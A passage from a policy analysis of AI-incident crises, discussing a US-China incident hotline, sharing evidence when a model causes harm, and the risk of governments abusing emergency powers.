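The most direct protection against war is the channel to China, which participants in all four RAND runs wanted to set up before a crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. A channel for AI incidents would also have to carry convincing evidence. If an American model had caused the harm, China might want to see the developer's records, and the United States might refuse to avoid revealing commercial or military secrets, much as it rejected inspections of biological research in 2001. Independent investigators could check the records for both sides, but the team at OpenAI did not publish until more than six weeks after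 the attack ended.

Preventing abuse of emergency powers is even harder, because the government that responds to the disaster may be the one that abuses them. Some of the power-concentration scenarios in the capability study involve people authorised to use the AI system. Better containment tools would not help if the government itself were misusing AI, so courts, legislatures and sunset clauses would have to prevent the abuse.

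The National Emergencies Act already lets an American president declare an emergency and take emergency powers without a special AI law, and Congress would struggle to end that emergency.
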